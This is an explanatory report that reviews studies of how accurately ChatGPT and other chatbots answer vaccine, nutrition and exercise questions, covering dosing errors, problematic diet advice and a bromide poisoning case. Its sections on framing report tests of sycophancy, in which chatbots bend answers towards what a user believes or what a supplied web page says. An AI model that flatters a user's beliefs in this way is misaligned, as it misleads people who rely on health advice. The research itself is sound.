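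### Ages, intervals and pregnancy

Chen and colleagues classified 150 wrong answers, chosen at random, 50 from each of the three best models. They put 74 down to overgeneralisation, meaning that the model chose a broad statement and ignored a condition specific to the vaccine. Another 48 broke a particular rule about the interval between doses (19), contraindications, which are reasons why a person should not have a vaccine (15), or age groups (14). A language model sorted the answers first, and two of the researchers then checked every label. The team cautions that the multiple-choice format itself may have pushed models towards the broad options.

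They describe two of the errors. In one, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three. That requirement matches the US schedule for the HPV vaccine at the time, which was two doses for people who started before turning 15 and three for those who started later. Health campaigns mostly address parents of children aged 11 or 12, so the training text probably mentions two doses far more often than three. A model that repeats the most common wording will be right for most people who ask, but a 16-year-old who started the vaccine on its advice would stop one dose short. The correct number also varies by country, and the WHO has accepted schedules with fewer doses since 2022.

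In the other, a model failed to recognise pregnancy as a reason to avoid a live vaccine. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella contains weakened live viruses, so doctors do not give it during pregnancy, as a precaution for the foetus. Here too, the general statement that the vaccine is safe and protects people well is true for almost everyone, but not for pregnant women. GPT-4's mistake in the Sassari test could do the opposite harm. A pregnant woman who knew to avoid live vaccines, and read that the hepatitis B vaccine was one, might refuse a vaccine that doctors can give her.

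Staff at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) found a similar weakness while informally testing chatbots. CHOP's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Vaccine Education* (2024) describes how they asked ChatGPT for a catch-up schedule for a six-year-old who had received one dose of pneumococcal vaccine. ChatGPT recommended another dose as soon as possible. But a child who has the first dose at 24 months or later needs only that one, and ChatGPT did not ask when the child had received it, as a nurse would have. It also named an older vaccine, PCV13, and left out its successors, PCV15 and PCV20.

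They then asked for the child's full schedule. Much of ChatGPT's answer was right, but it listed the flu vaccine as optional when the official US advice was a yearly dose for every child of that age. It also listed the HPV vaccine, which US doctors did not give before the age of nine.

VaxEval can't detect this kind of failure, because a multiple-choice question has to contain everything needed to answer it. Parents leave out details, often because they don't know which ones matter. Recognising the right interval among four options is also easier than producing it unprompted. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well the models retrieve facts. They didn't give the test to vaccination experts or members of the public, so nobody knows whether 82.5% on dosing is worse than a typical family doctor would score from memory, though doctors can look at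 the schedule.

### HPV questions from a 22-year-old

ChatGPT's answers about the HPV vaccine can be roughly compared over time. For *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026), a team at Purdue University in Indiana tested the free version of ChatGPT and three other chatbots in February 2025. The researchers posed as 22-year-old men and women and asked the chatbots 21 to 24 questions. They adapted some from a scale that psychologists use to measure belief in vaccine conspiracies, and others from popular Google searches.

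They found no wrong figures in any of the conversations, and no chatbot opposed vaccination. ChatGPT correctly recommended two doses for people who start between the ages of 9 and 14. It also used the age it was given, discussing whether 22 was too late to start, whereas GPT-3.5 had ignored the age of Koh's 28-year-old. But the replies were long, averaging 436 words, and a reader would have needed about an eleventh-grade education to follow them comfortably.

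The team also asked whether someone who has had a life-threatening allergic reaction to the HPV vaccine should get vaccinated. The standard advice is no, because such a reaction to an earlier dose is a contraindication. ChatGPT advised talking to an allergist or immunologist first. Laily reports that none of the chatbots directly advised against vaccination, although the paper quotes a reply in which Docus, a paid health chatbot, said that such people should not continue with the series.

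ChatGPT's answer is not dangerous, since an allergist would stop the patient. But it presents a firm rule as something to discuss, and counting wrong figures does not capture this. ChatGPT often refers people to a professional, which makes its answers to hesitant parents safer but can also make it hard to tell whether the model knows the rule.

### Ninety questions in Polish

The most recent vaccine comparison, *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026), tested four chatbots in Polish on 90 multiple-choice questions from a Polish government-backed website on vaccination. The tests used the free versions that require no login and took place in March 2026, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.3.

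Google's Gemini answered 88 questions correctly, DeepSeek 87, Microsoft's Copilot 83 and ChatGPT 77. ChatGPT's 86% has a margin of error of about seven points. The paper concludes that the four performed comparably because only two of the six pairings showed a significant difference. By the counts in its table, those two were ChatGPT against Gemini and ChatGPT against DeepSeek, and ChatGPT scored lower in both. The paper's text names Copilot and DeepSeek as one of the two pairs, but their scores of 83 and 87 don't support that. Copilot also ran on a version of GPT-5.3, so the six-question gap between it and ChatGPT may come from chance or from differences in how Microsoft and OpenAI set up their products.

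ChatGPT's 13 errors were spread across many topics, with no more than two on any one. It wrongly answered questions on recent changes to the Polish vaccination schedule and on the reasons for vaccinating children against Covid-19. It also chose the wrong answer on whether the mRNA in Covid-19 vaccines causes long-term adverse reactions. That question is about a myth, so the pattern has exceptions. The researchers suspect that the large amount of Covid misinformation in Polish may have got into the training data. All four chatbots picked the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine, so that question may have been badly written.

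The website and its quizzes are public, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training. If so, accuracy on unfamiliar questions could be lower than 86%. Exposure to the answers would not explain why ChatGPT came last, unless the other developers had collected more Polish text.

Siebielec and Raciborski also asked two open questions, about where to find vaccine information and about the advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccination. They judged all the answers correct but too vague to be useful on their own. The chatbots used terms such as "herd immunity" without explaining them, even though the prompt described the reader as a layperson.

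### Why myths are easier, and what newer models change

Part of the difference between myths and rules in VaxEval probably arises because the answers to myth questions are easier to guess. "Do vaccines cause autism?" has one answer for everybody, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice version will often look absurd. But the contrast also appears in other kinds of test. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, in which nine experts gave GPT-4o 8.9 out of 10 for scientific accuracy, cites two earlier results. Fiore and colleagues found that GPT-4 and a Gemini model answered 94.7% of 38 questions about WHO-listed myths appropriately, while Barut and colleagues reported full agreement in only 47.7% of cases on rabies prophylaxis. Whether a bitten person needs rabies injections, and how many, depends on the wound, the animal and any earlier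 vaccination.

The training data offer a good explanation for why ChatGPT is better at rebutting famous myths than at giving dosing rules. They contain many rebuttals of these myths, and the rebuttals are the same for every reader. A dosing rule is found in fewer places, has several conditions attached, and often appears alongside an older version. ChatGPT has to retrieve the right version and then apply it to the right person.

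GPT-5 models still seem to handle vaccine myths well. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5 and two rival models rejected all eleven myths tested. There is much less evidence on how GPT-5 models handle vaccination rules. The VaxEval results and the tests by the Sassari, Santiago, Singapore and Purdue teams all predate GPT-5, and only the Polish quiz used a GPT-5 model. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania check from October 2026, but no large published test seems to have covered vaccination with a GPT-6 model.

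The closest recent evidence comes from outside vaccination. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, reviewers judged 132 of 150 ChatGPT-5.5 replies to patients' respiratory questions (88.0%) clinically acceptable. They found a major factual error in four replies and a major safety error in five. Newer models that look up the current schedule should do better on vaccine rules than GPT-4o did from memory. They would still need to notice when a rule depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as the date of a child's first dose, and ask about it. VaxEval and the Polish quiz could not measure whether a model does this, even if they were run on GPT-6.

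## How accurate ChatGPT is on diet, exercise and other habits

Good advice on diet and exercise often depends on a person's age, illnesses and medicines, so a chatbot that does not ask about them ought to do worse on these topics than on vaccines. The first tests showed little sign of this, mostly because general answers were enough for their questions.

### Good marks in 2023

John Ayers of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues published one of the earliest studies, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions*, in JAMA Network Open in June 2023. They asked ChatGPT 23 plainly worded questions, 14 of them about addiction, including smoking, and the rest about violence, mental health and physical complaints. They judged 21 of the answers (91%) to be based on evidence. Only five answers, two of them about addiction, referred the user to a specific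 service such as a helpline. This matters because smokers who get telephone counselling are more likely to quit than those who try alone. ChatGPT still did far better than the voice assistants of the time. In an earlier test, Siri, Alexa and three others together recognised 5% of the addiction questions.

In the same year, *Comparison of Answers between ChatGPT and Human Dieticians to Common Nutrition Questions* compared ChatGPT's answers to eight questions with those of the Dutch dietitians who supplied the questions. Graders from several countries scored ChatGPT higher overall on five questions and the dietitians higher on none. ChatGPT also scored higher on scientific correctness for five questions. The written format took away some of the dietitians' advantage, because in a clinic they can ask what a patient already eats. Still, the results suggest that even the 2023 version of ChatGPT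 could give the standard answers to common nutrition questions.

### Questions written to draw out bad advice

Tiller's group designed its test, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, to look for failures. The group put ten questions in each of five fields, including vaccines and nutrition, to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok, which produced 250 answers in all. Two experts in each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, using criteria the group had set beforehand.

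The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) gives two examples of the group's questions, whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. A good answer to the second has to reject the assumption that there are benefits, since raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria and has no proven advantage over pasteurised milk. A chatbot that simply answers the question as asked will suggest an amount.

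The experts found 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) problematic, 75 of them somewhat and 49 highly. The highly problematic answers made up about one in five of all the answers (19.6%) and about two in five of the problematic ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer mistakenly reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous.

Results varied a good deal by field. Tiller and colleagues compared the fields using z-scores, which measure how far a result is from the one expected if the fields did not differ. Scores above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance, and a positive score here means more problematic answers than expected.

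| Field | Mean z-score |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

Tiller says in The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, that the experts rated 72% of the 50 nutrition answers as ineffective or harmful if followed. That is 36 answers, which leaves 88 problematic ones among the 200 in the other four fields, or 44%.

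According to BMJ Group, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were replies to open-ended questions. These typically asked for a list, while closed questions usually had one correct answer. A list leaves more room for error, and a chatbot asked for five supplements may name five even if only two work.

ChatGPT's results are based on 50 answers, ten in each field, and ten are too few to say much about its nutrition advice. The paper found no significant difference in quality among the five chatbots (p = 0.566). Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers (29 of 50) rated problematic, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other four. BMJ Group describes those 29 answers as *highly* problematic, but the figure presumably covers both grades of problematic answer. If all 29 were highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have had only 20 between them, and Grok's z-score would have been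 much larger than the 2.07 in the paper.

Tiller's paper gives the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, but this is probably a mislabelling. OpenAI had switched free users to GPT-4o mini in the summer of 2024, and *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI)* (Solomon and Laye, 2025) lists that as the free model in October 2024, four months before Tiller's group ran its test. Either model is much weaker than the ones free users get in December 2026. Tiller told The New York Times that chatbots were probably giving more appropriate answers by then, though he doubted that all their problems had gone.

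### References and reading level

Tiller's group also asked the chatbots for scientific references to support their answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The experts scored the references for accuracy and completeness. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. Some of the cited papers do not exist.

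The sports nutritionist Asker Jeukendrup, a co-author, adds in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that no chatbot produced a complete and accurate reference list for any question. He thinks this matters because readers take author names and journal titles as a sign that an answer rests on evidence. A model writing a reference from memory combines likely surnames, a likely title and a likely journal, just as it predicts the words in any other sentence, so we would expect some references to be only partly right. We can infer little from this about the links ChatGPT shows after a web search, since those at least lead to pages the system has fetched.

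For readability, the group used the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. An answer that averages 20 words a sentence and 1.7 syllables a word scores about 43. All five chatbots averaged between 30 and 50, a level that suits college students. Someone who asks about protein powder and struggles with the text may well skip the sentence about kidney disease but remember the number of grams.

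### What newer tests of ordinary questions found

A test from May 2026 used a much better model and did not try to trick it. For *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 192 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets from Google Trends, health websites and forums, and kept 58. Ten people with no medical background checked that the wording sounded natural. The team, from hospitals in China, put each question once, in English, to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 Thinking) and four other chatbots. Five raters trained in clinical nutrition, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, compared the replies with reference answers the team had prepared.

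A majority of the raters judged 51 of ChatGPT's 58 answers safe (87.9%, with a plausible range of about 77% to 94%). ChatGPT's median accuracy was 4 out of 5. DeepSeek had one more safe answer than ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Doubao had seven fewer, but no difference in safety between chatbots was statistically significant.

The five chatbots gave 47 unsafe answers, all in reply to 14 of the 58 questions. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to seven of those 14, and that half describes the risk better than the overall figure of 87.9% does. The 14 questions concerned vitamin B12, iodine from seaweed, selenium from Brazil nuts, pregnancy, feeding infants, kidney and thyroid disease, lasting fatigue, and numbness or other nerve symptoms after going vegan.

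According to Zhou and colleagues, many of the unsafe answers combined correct general information with an ambiguity that could hurt someone. For example, plant foods do not supply vitamin B12 reliably and a long shortage can damage the nerves, so the sound advice for vegans is to take a supplement or eat fortified food. If an answer says this but adds that some seaweeds also contain B12, the reader may decide to skip the supplement. A vegan with tingling feet needs a blood test soon, and an answer that lists B12-rich foods without saying so could delay the test.

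The 87.9% figure probably overstates ChatGPT's accuracy as a guide for individuals, because the team removed highly individual questions about diagnosis and treatment before the test, leaving questions that general guidance could answer. ChatGPT's replies were also hard to read, with an average Flesch score of 39.5.

Some low scores in this field reflect missing information more than wrong information. In October 2024 Solomon and Laye asked six chatbots, including the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, how an endurance athlete should eat for daily training and for a marathon. They scored the replies against criteria from three sets of sports nutrition guidelines, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. For the day or two before the race, for example, the expected answer was 7–12 grams of carbohydrate per kilogram of body weight per day, or 490–840 grams for a 70 kg runner. Accuracy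 ranged from 31% for one version of Claude to 74% for one version of Gemini.

But the raters gave an answer the lowest accuracy mark on a criterion if it included none of the content they expected, and one criterion was advising the athlete to consult a dietitian. An answer with perfect carbohydrate figures but nothing on hydration would lose accuracy marks even if everything it said was true. GPT-4o gave the most complete answers of the six chatbots. When Solomon and Laye used a long, careful prompt instead of a one-line question, Claude's accuracy improved, while ChatGPT's hardly changed. On multiple-choice questions based on a sports nutrition certification exam, the six chatbots scored between 61% and 89%.

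Exercise advice shows the same pattern. Amanda Zaleski and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for exercise recommendations for 26 groups of people, such as healthy adults and people with particular illnesses, and compared them with American guidelines. About 91% of what ChatGPT said was accurate, but it covered only 41% of what the guidelines called for. More than half of the errors were about whether the person needed a doctor's clearance before starting. Researchers have studied ChatGPT's advice on alcohol and sleep much less than its advice on diet and exercise.

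### Diet plans for teenagers

Writing a diet plan is harder than answering a question, because the quantities have to add up. Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026), in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, invented an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl, all aged 15. Writing in Turkish as each teenager, they gave an age, height and weight and asked, "Can you write me a 3-day weight loss nutrition plan?" They used the free versions of five chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and got 60 days of menus. A dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a one-day menu for each teenager as the reference.

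On average, the chatbots' menus contained 695 fewer calories a day than the dietitian's. They had about 115 fewer grams of carbohydrate, which at four calories a gram accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The mix of nutrients also differed.

| Share of energy from | Guideline range | Dietitian | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 45–65% | 44–46% | 32–36% |
| Fat | 25–35% | 36–37% | 42–45% |
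| Protein | 10–30% | 18–20% | 22–24% |

The dietitian's menus were slightly above the guideline range for fat, and one person's menu for one day is a weak standard. The statistics treat the 60 days as independent, although each chatbot wrote them three at a time, so the margin of error of about 100 calories either way is too narrow. These weaknesses are too small to explain a gap of 695 calories. The paper's main analysis pools the five chatbots, which differed significantly in calories, so the 695 figure may be too high or too low for ChatGPT.

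Part of the gap arises because the dietitian cut no calories for the two overweight teenagers, following guidance that they should hold their weight steady while they grow. The chatbots gave them weight-loss menus, as the prompt asked. The dietitian cut about 500 calories a day for the two obese teenagers, so if the average gap applied to them, the chatbots' menus would have left them about 1,200 calories a day short of what they burn. Bilen and colleagues warn that very restrictive eating at this age raises the risk of eating disorders.

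*ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management*, by Özlü Karahan and Kenger, reports other faults in weight-loss menus. The menus often exceeded the recommended amount of saturated fat and consistently fell short on calcium, potassium and vitamin B1. The researchers told ChatGPT each person's body mass index and activity level, but this hardly changed the menus. Repeating the same prompt later, however, could change them significantly.

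### The man who replaced table salt with bromide

In August 2025, doctors in Seattle described a patient who had poisoned himself after using ChatGPT. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* gives a full account. The 60-year-old man had read about the harm table salt (sodium chloride) can do and noticed that the advice was always to cut down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to eliminate chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

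He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. A blood test falsely showed too much chloride because large amounts of bromide interfere with the test. After a day in hospital he was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. They diagnosed bromism, a syndrome that was common when sedatives contained bromide but is now rare. He recovered over about three weeks.

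The doctors established that the patient had taken bromide and that it had very probably made him ill. Their only evidence of ChatGPT's role was his account of reading there that bromide could replace chloride. They never saw the conversation, and guessed from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The Jerusalem Post reported their statement that they could never know exactly what ChatGPT had told him, but it also stated as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap without a specific health warning.

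The missing wording matters because the swap makes sense in some settings, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may have answered a chemistry question correctly if the man asked what could replace chloride and did not mention food, but the answer was dangerous if he said he wanted to season his dinner. News reports also differ on whether he saw a caution. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) presents the remark about cleaning as something he had read, while Live Science attributes it to the doctors.

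The doctors tried to reconstruct the exchange by asking GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. Its reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man could have received a similar answer, but this test doesn't show that he did, since the model's replies vary and can depend on earlier parts of a conversation. The title of the published report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is worded more carefully than many of the headlines were. OpenAI told Live Science that, under its terms, users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

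One case cannot show how often this happens, but it reveals a weakness that the tests mostly miss, because their questions are clearly about food or health.

### Why lifestyle answers are worse than vaccine answers

Some of the gap between vaccines and lifestyle in Tiller's study may come from its design. Each field had its own pair of experts, so a strict pair in nutrition and a lenient pair in vaccines could produce a difference even if the answers were equally good. Each field also had only ten questions, and there is no way to make sure that the trick questions about diet were as tricky as those about vaccines. But with z-scores of +4.35 and −2.57, the whole gap seems unlikely to be an artefact.

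One explanation is that official pages, such as the WHO's, state vaccine myths and rebut them. Cancer fits this well, since large charities and government institutes answer patients' questions about it in great detail, and the chatbots did nearly as well on cancer as on vaccines. Nutrition fits less obviously, because governments also publish a great deal about it, and the US government even has its own nutrition chatbot. But most of that text says what people should eat and seldom addresses new claims from sellers and influencers. Repeated advice to eat more vegetables teaches a model little about whether a greens powder works.

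Jeukendrup argues that nutrition and athletic performance are already saturated with commercial claims, oversimplified messages and pseudoscience, and that a chatbot trained on such material can present it with authority. Bilen and colleagues suspect something similar behind the low-carbohydrate menus in their study, since ketogenic and other low-carb diets dominate weight-loss content online. Chatbots from five different companies all favoured low-carb menus, perhaps because they had learned from much the same websites. Another possible reason is that they had all been asked to help with weight loss, and cutting bread and rice is an obvious way to do that.

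Commercial content cannot be the whole explanation either. Private clinics heavily promote unproven stem cell treatments, yet the chatbots did only slightly worse than expected on stem cells, by a margin that could be chance. Alternative cancer cures are also a large business, but the chatbots did well on cancer. The most likely explanation is that commercial claims do the most damage where few authoritative pages contradict them.

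Weaker evidence probably contributes as well. Researchers can test a vaccine in a trial with tens of thousands of people and count infections, but they can rarely assign people to a diet for twenty years, so much of nutrition science relies on asking people what they eat and seeing who falls ill. Older studies of this kind found, for example, that moderate drinkers were healthier than non-drinkers, but some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill. Later analyses that allowed for this found little or no benefit from moderate drinking. The training data contain both the older and the newer studies, and many more newspaper articles about the older ones. A model that answers from memory could therefore repeat the claim, once made by respectable sources, that a nightly glass of wine is good for the heart.

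Answers are also harder to grade when the evidence is uncertain. Nutrition experts may disagree about how much protein an older runner needs, while vaccine experts agree that vaccines don't contain microchips. When the evidence is mixed, graders mark down confident answers for overstating it and may mark down balanced ones for false balance.

Finally, lifestyle advice depends more on the person than vaccination advice does. The Star describes Andrew Weir, a teacher in Colorado who uses ChatGPT to track his sodium and potassium. He says that eating more spinach and bananas, among other changes, has helped lower his blood pressure. The same foods could harm someone with advanced kidney disease, whose body cannot clear the extra potassium. The article also describes Alex Rawdin, who followed a ketogenic diet for several weeks on the advice of a different chatbot, Tomo. He has had kidney stones,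 and his doctor had advised him to go easy on animal protein. Tomo had not asked about this, and advised him to stop the diet only after he remembered and mentioned it.

This explanation fits the vegan study and the teenagers' menus well, and it resembles the vaccine results, where models did worse on rules about age, pregnancy and intervals than on myths. It does little to explain the results of Tiller's group, because the premise of its raw milk question is wrong for everybody. The problem there was that models accepted a false premise, which newer models are more likely to have learned to resist. Noticing that a user might have kidney stones is harder, unless the user has connected their medical records or mentions the condition.

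## How wording, language, model version and marking change the result

Published scores for ChatGPT's medical answers range from about 50% to above 90%, and reviews that pool earlier tests also differ widely. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Medical Responses* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combined 17 studies from early 2023 and found an accuracy of 56%. *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy* pooled tests about keyhole hip surgery and found 88.6%.

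Within each review, the studies also disagreed far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that comes from real differences rather than sampling error, was 87% in the first review and 85% in the second. The average from either review is therefore a poor guide to what the next test will find.

Part of the gap comes from the type of question. Wei's 17 studies all used multiple-choice questions, many presumably written to examine doctors, while the hip studies used questions that patients ask. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* found the same contrast within one test of 256 questions about a common tumour of the pituitary gland. ChatGPT got 47.4% of the exam-bank questions fully right, 71.7% of the patients' questions and 78.3% of those based on guidelines. Questions about boosters or protein powder are much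 more like the patients' questions, so Wei's 56% is probably too low for them.

### The same myth from a sceptic and a believer

People who believe a false claim seldom ask about it neutrally. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested whether the way a question is framed changes a chatbot's answer, using eleven myths that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, had collected to rebut. The five authors, all Pfizer employees in Germany, put each myth to GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in two ways. As a curious sceptic, they asked, "Is it true that…?" As a convinced believer, they said that clear evidence and an expert consensus supported the myth, and asked the chatbot to compile that evidence.

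Language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, but here they were not. Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. Pfizer sells vaccines, but the experts judged only whether an answer refuted the myth, which left little room for favour. GPT-5 had no failures in its 22 answers, but with so few answers its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

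The believer did get answers that were less clear and harder to read. For the sceptic, 97% of answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 70% for the believer. GPT-5's Flesch Reading Ease score fell from 35.9 to 30.1, close to the level of text for graduates. The study also covered only short, well-known myths, each raised in a single message. A believer who argues back for ten messages would be a harder test.

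### When adding evidence made ChatGPT worse

ChatGPT was much easier to sway in its first months. In *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear* (2023), Bevan Koopman of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Guido Zuccon of the University of Queensland tested it on 100 questions about treatments, each with a known answer of yes or no. One was whether drinking vinegar dissolves a fish bone stuck in the throat (it doesn't, and swallowing vinegar can be dangerous). They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

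Koopman and Zuccon also turned every question into a negative, so that "Can X treat Y?" became "X can't treat Y?", which reversed the correct answer. Then they added a web page to each of 35 of the original questions. Some pages recommended the treatment and others advised against it. In one version of each experiment, ChatGPT had to answer yes or no. In the other it could also say "unsure", which they counted as wrong.

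| What ChatGPT received | Correct when it had to say yes or no | Correct when it could say "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 80% | 33% |
| The question as a negative | 56% | 4% |
| The question with a web page | 63% | 28% |

Some of the drop in accuracy on the negative questions may come from the marking. If someone asks, "Vinegar can't dissolve a fish bone?", the reply "No" usually means that it can't, which is right. But the marking scheme required "Yes", and in most cases the researchers recorded only the first word of the reply.

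The loss of accuracy from the web pages looks more solid. An earlier version of the paper, *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (Zuccon and Koopman, 2023), examined the questions ChatGPT got wrong when given a page. ChatGPT had already got about half of them wrong without the page, and the page changed its answer from right to wrong on the rest.

Most of the fall in ChatGPT's accuracy from 80% to 28% came from allowing it to answer "unsure", which cut accuracy to 33% even without a web page. With a page and that option, ChatGPT answered "unsure" 62% of the time, and about three-quarters of its other answers were right (28% out of 38%). CSIRO (2024) announced the findings by saying that ChatGPT becomes less reliable the more evidence it receives, with accuracy as low as 28%, but the study only compared one web page with none.

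Koopman and Zuccon counted "unsure" as wrong because such replies can still mislead. ChatGPT answered "unsure" to the fish bone question but added that vinegar might help, which could encourage someone to drink it. The rule is harsher on a question such as whether zinc helps with a cold, also among the 100, because trials of zinc have given mixed results and an honest doctor might also be unsure.

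Koopman told CSIRO that the team was not sure why evidence made the answers worse, but suggested it might add noise. A simpler explanation is that many of the pages were wrong. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) gave several models three passages from Google's top results along with each question. The models hardly ever failed when all three passages had the right answer, and accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong. Koopman and Zuccon also wrote that even correct evidence lowered accuracy, but they sorted their pages by whether each one favoured the treatment, not by whether it was correct. Their 63% shows how easily a bad page could mislead the ChatGPT of 2023, but it doesn't predict how well ChatGPT does when a search engine picks the pages.

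Adding an instruction about sources could also raise the score. On 50 questions from 2022, ChatGPT got 76% right when Fernández-Pichel and colleagues sent only the question, and 90% when they added an "expert" instruction that seemed to steer it towards reputable medical knowledge. GPT-4 gained only two points, from 86% to 88%. Few people write such instructions, so a study that uses them tends to report a better score than the public gets.

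### English, Spanish and other languages

Joshi, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT and Vaccine Hesitancy*, gave ChatGPT a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure parents' doubts about vaccines. It has nine statements, such as "Childhood vaccines are effective", and is scored from 1 (no hesitancy) to 5. In September 2023 they ran it 30 times each in English, French and Spanish, using GPT-3.5, the model that free users had. The average score was 1.90 in English, 1.50 in French and 1.40 in Spanish, all lower than the roughly 2.2 that parents scored in an earlier survey.

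ChatGPT's answers seemed most hesitant in English, and the gap with Spanish and French persisted when the team switched to GPT-4. But most of the gap was the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". The English prompt also listed the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while the Spanish and French prompts listed them in the opposite order. Language models can favour an option because of its position, so the order may account for some of the gap.

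A questionnaire score also doesn't directly measure how accurate an answer is. In *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC*, Joshi, Ha and colleagues took 16 frequently asked questions about childhood vaccines from the CDC's website and asked GPT-4 each one three times in English and three times in Spanish. Two bilingual students marked the 96 answers and the CDC's own, without knowing which was which. They found almost no misinformation in either language. Only three answers raised any concern, and in each case only one student marked the answer down.

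The students agreed on 98% of their accuracy marks, yet their Cohen's kappa was −0.01, because nearly every answer passed.

ChatGPT's Spanish was less natural than its English. Some sentences read like word-for-word translations, and some answers put English terms such as "herd immunity" in quotation marks although Spanish has its own terms. The English answers required almost a thirteenth-grade education and the Spanish ones about an eighth-grade education, but the researchers used a different readability formula for each language, so the gap may not be real. The CDC's English pages were also well above the recommended sixth-grade level.

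English and Spanish are two of the most common languages online, so the more worrying gaps in accuracy may be in less common languages. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) translated 1,975 health claims that British and EU regulators allow on food, such as that calcium is needed for normal bones. They asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, whether the evidence supported each claim. On average, the models were right for about 97% of the claims in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. They were slightly more accurate in Portuguese than in English.

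All of those claims were true, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The test can therefore show that models doubt true claims more often in Persian, but not whether they accept more false ones, which is the greater danger with supplements.

Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 English claims from news reports, official pages and scientific abstracts, which fact-checkers had labelled true or false. The models got between 28% and 44% of these wrong. In the full collection, about 63% of the claims with a clear label are true, so always answering "true" would probably have beaten the weakest model. The drop from 97% accuracy in English is larger than any gap between languages in the first test. Chen and colleagues' vaccine benchmark also suggests that language matters less than the choice of questions, since GPT-4o did about equally well in English,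 Spanish and Chinese when the questions were the same.

### Which model, on which day

Journals take months to publish test results, and OpenAI replaces its models in the meantime. Koopman and Zuccon's first results were public in February 2023, but CSIRO announced the study in April 2024, more than a year after paying users got access to GPT-4. Siebielec and Raciborski ran their Polish vaccine quiz in March 2026 and published it that June, which is unusually quick, but by July the free version had moved from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5.

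Sometimes it is unclear which model the researchers tested. The German myths study reports putting its questions to GPT-5 in July 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until 7 August, so either the month or the model is wrong. If the month is right, the study did not test GPT-5. Free users had GPT-4o at the time. Wei and colleagues found that this problem was common in early research. Of the 60 studies they reviewed, 20 gave neither the version of ChatGPT nor the date, and another 16 gave only the date.

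People who pay for ChatGPT often get a better model, and Marco Dettori told Finnegan that this could widen the gap in health information between rich and poor countries. But there is limited evidence that paying helps with ordinary health questions. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues made nine comparisons between GPT-4 and the ordinary ChatGPT model and found no significant difference in seven. With only 50 questions per comparison, though, they could have missed a gap of several points.

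The same model can also change its answer from one day to the next. In the pituitary study, only 68.4% of ChatGPT's responses were consistent when researchers repeated the question. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, 33 doctors marked ChatGPT's answers to 284 questions on a scale from 1 to 6. When ChatGPT answered 34 of the lowest-scoring questions again 8 to 17 days later, their median mark rose from 2 to 4.

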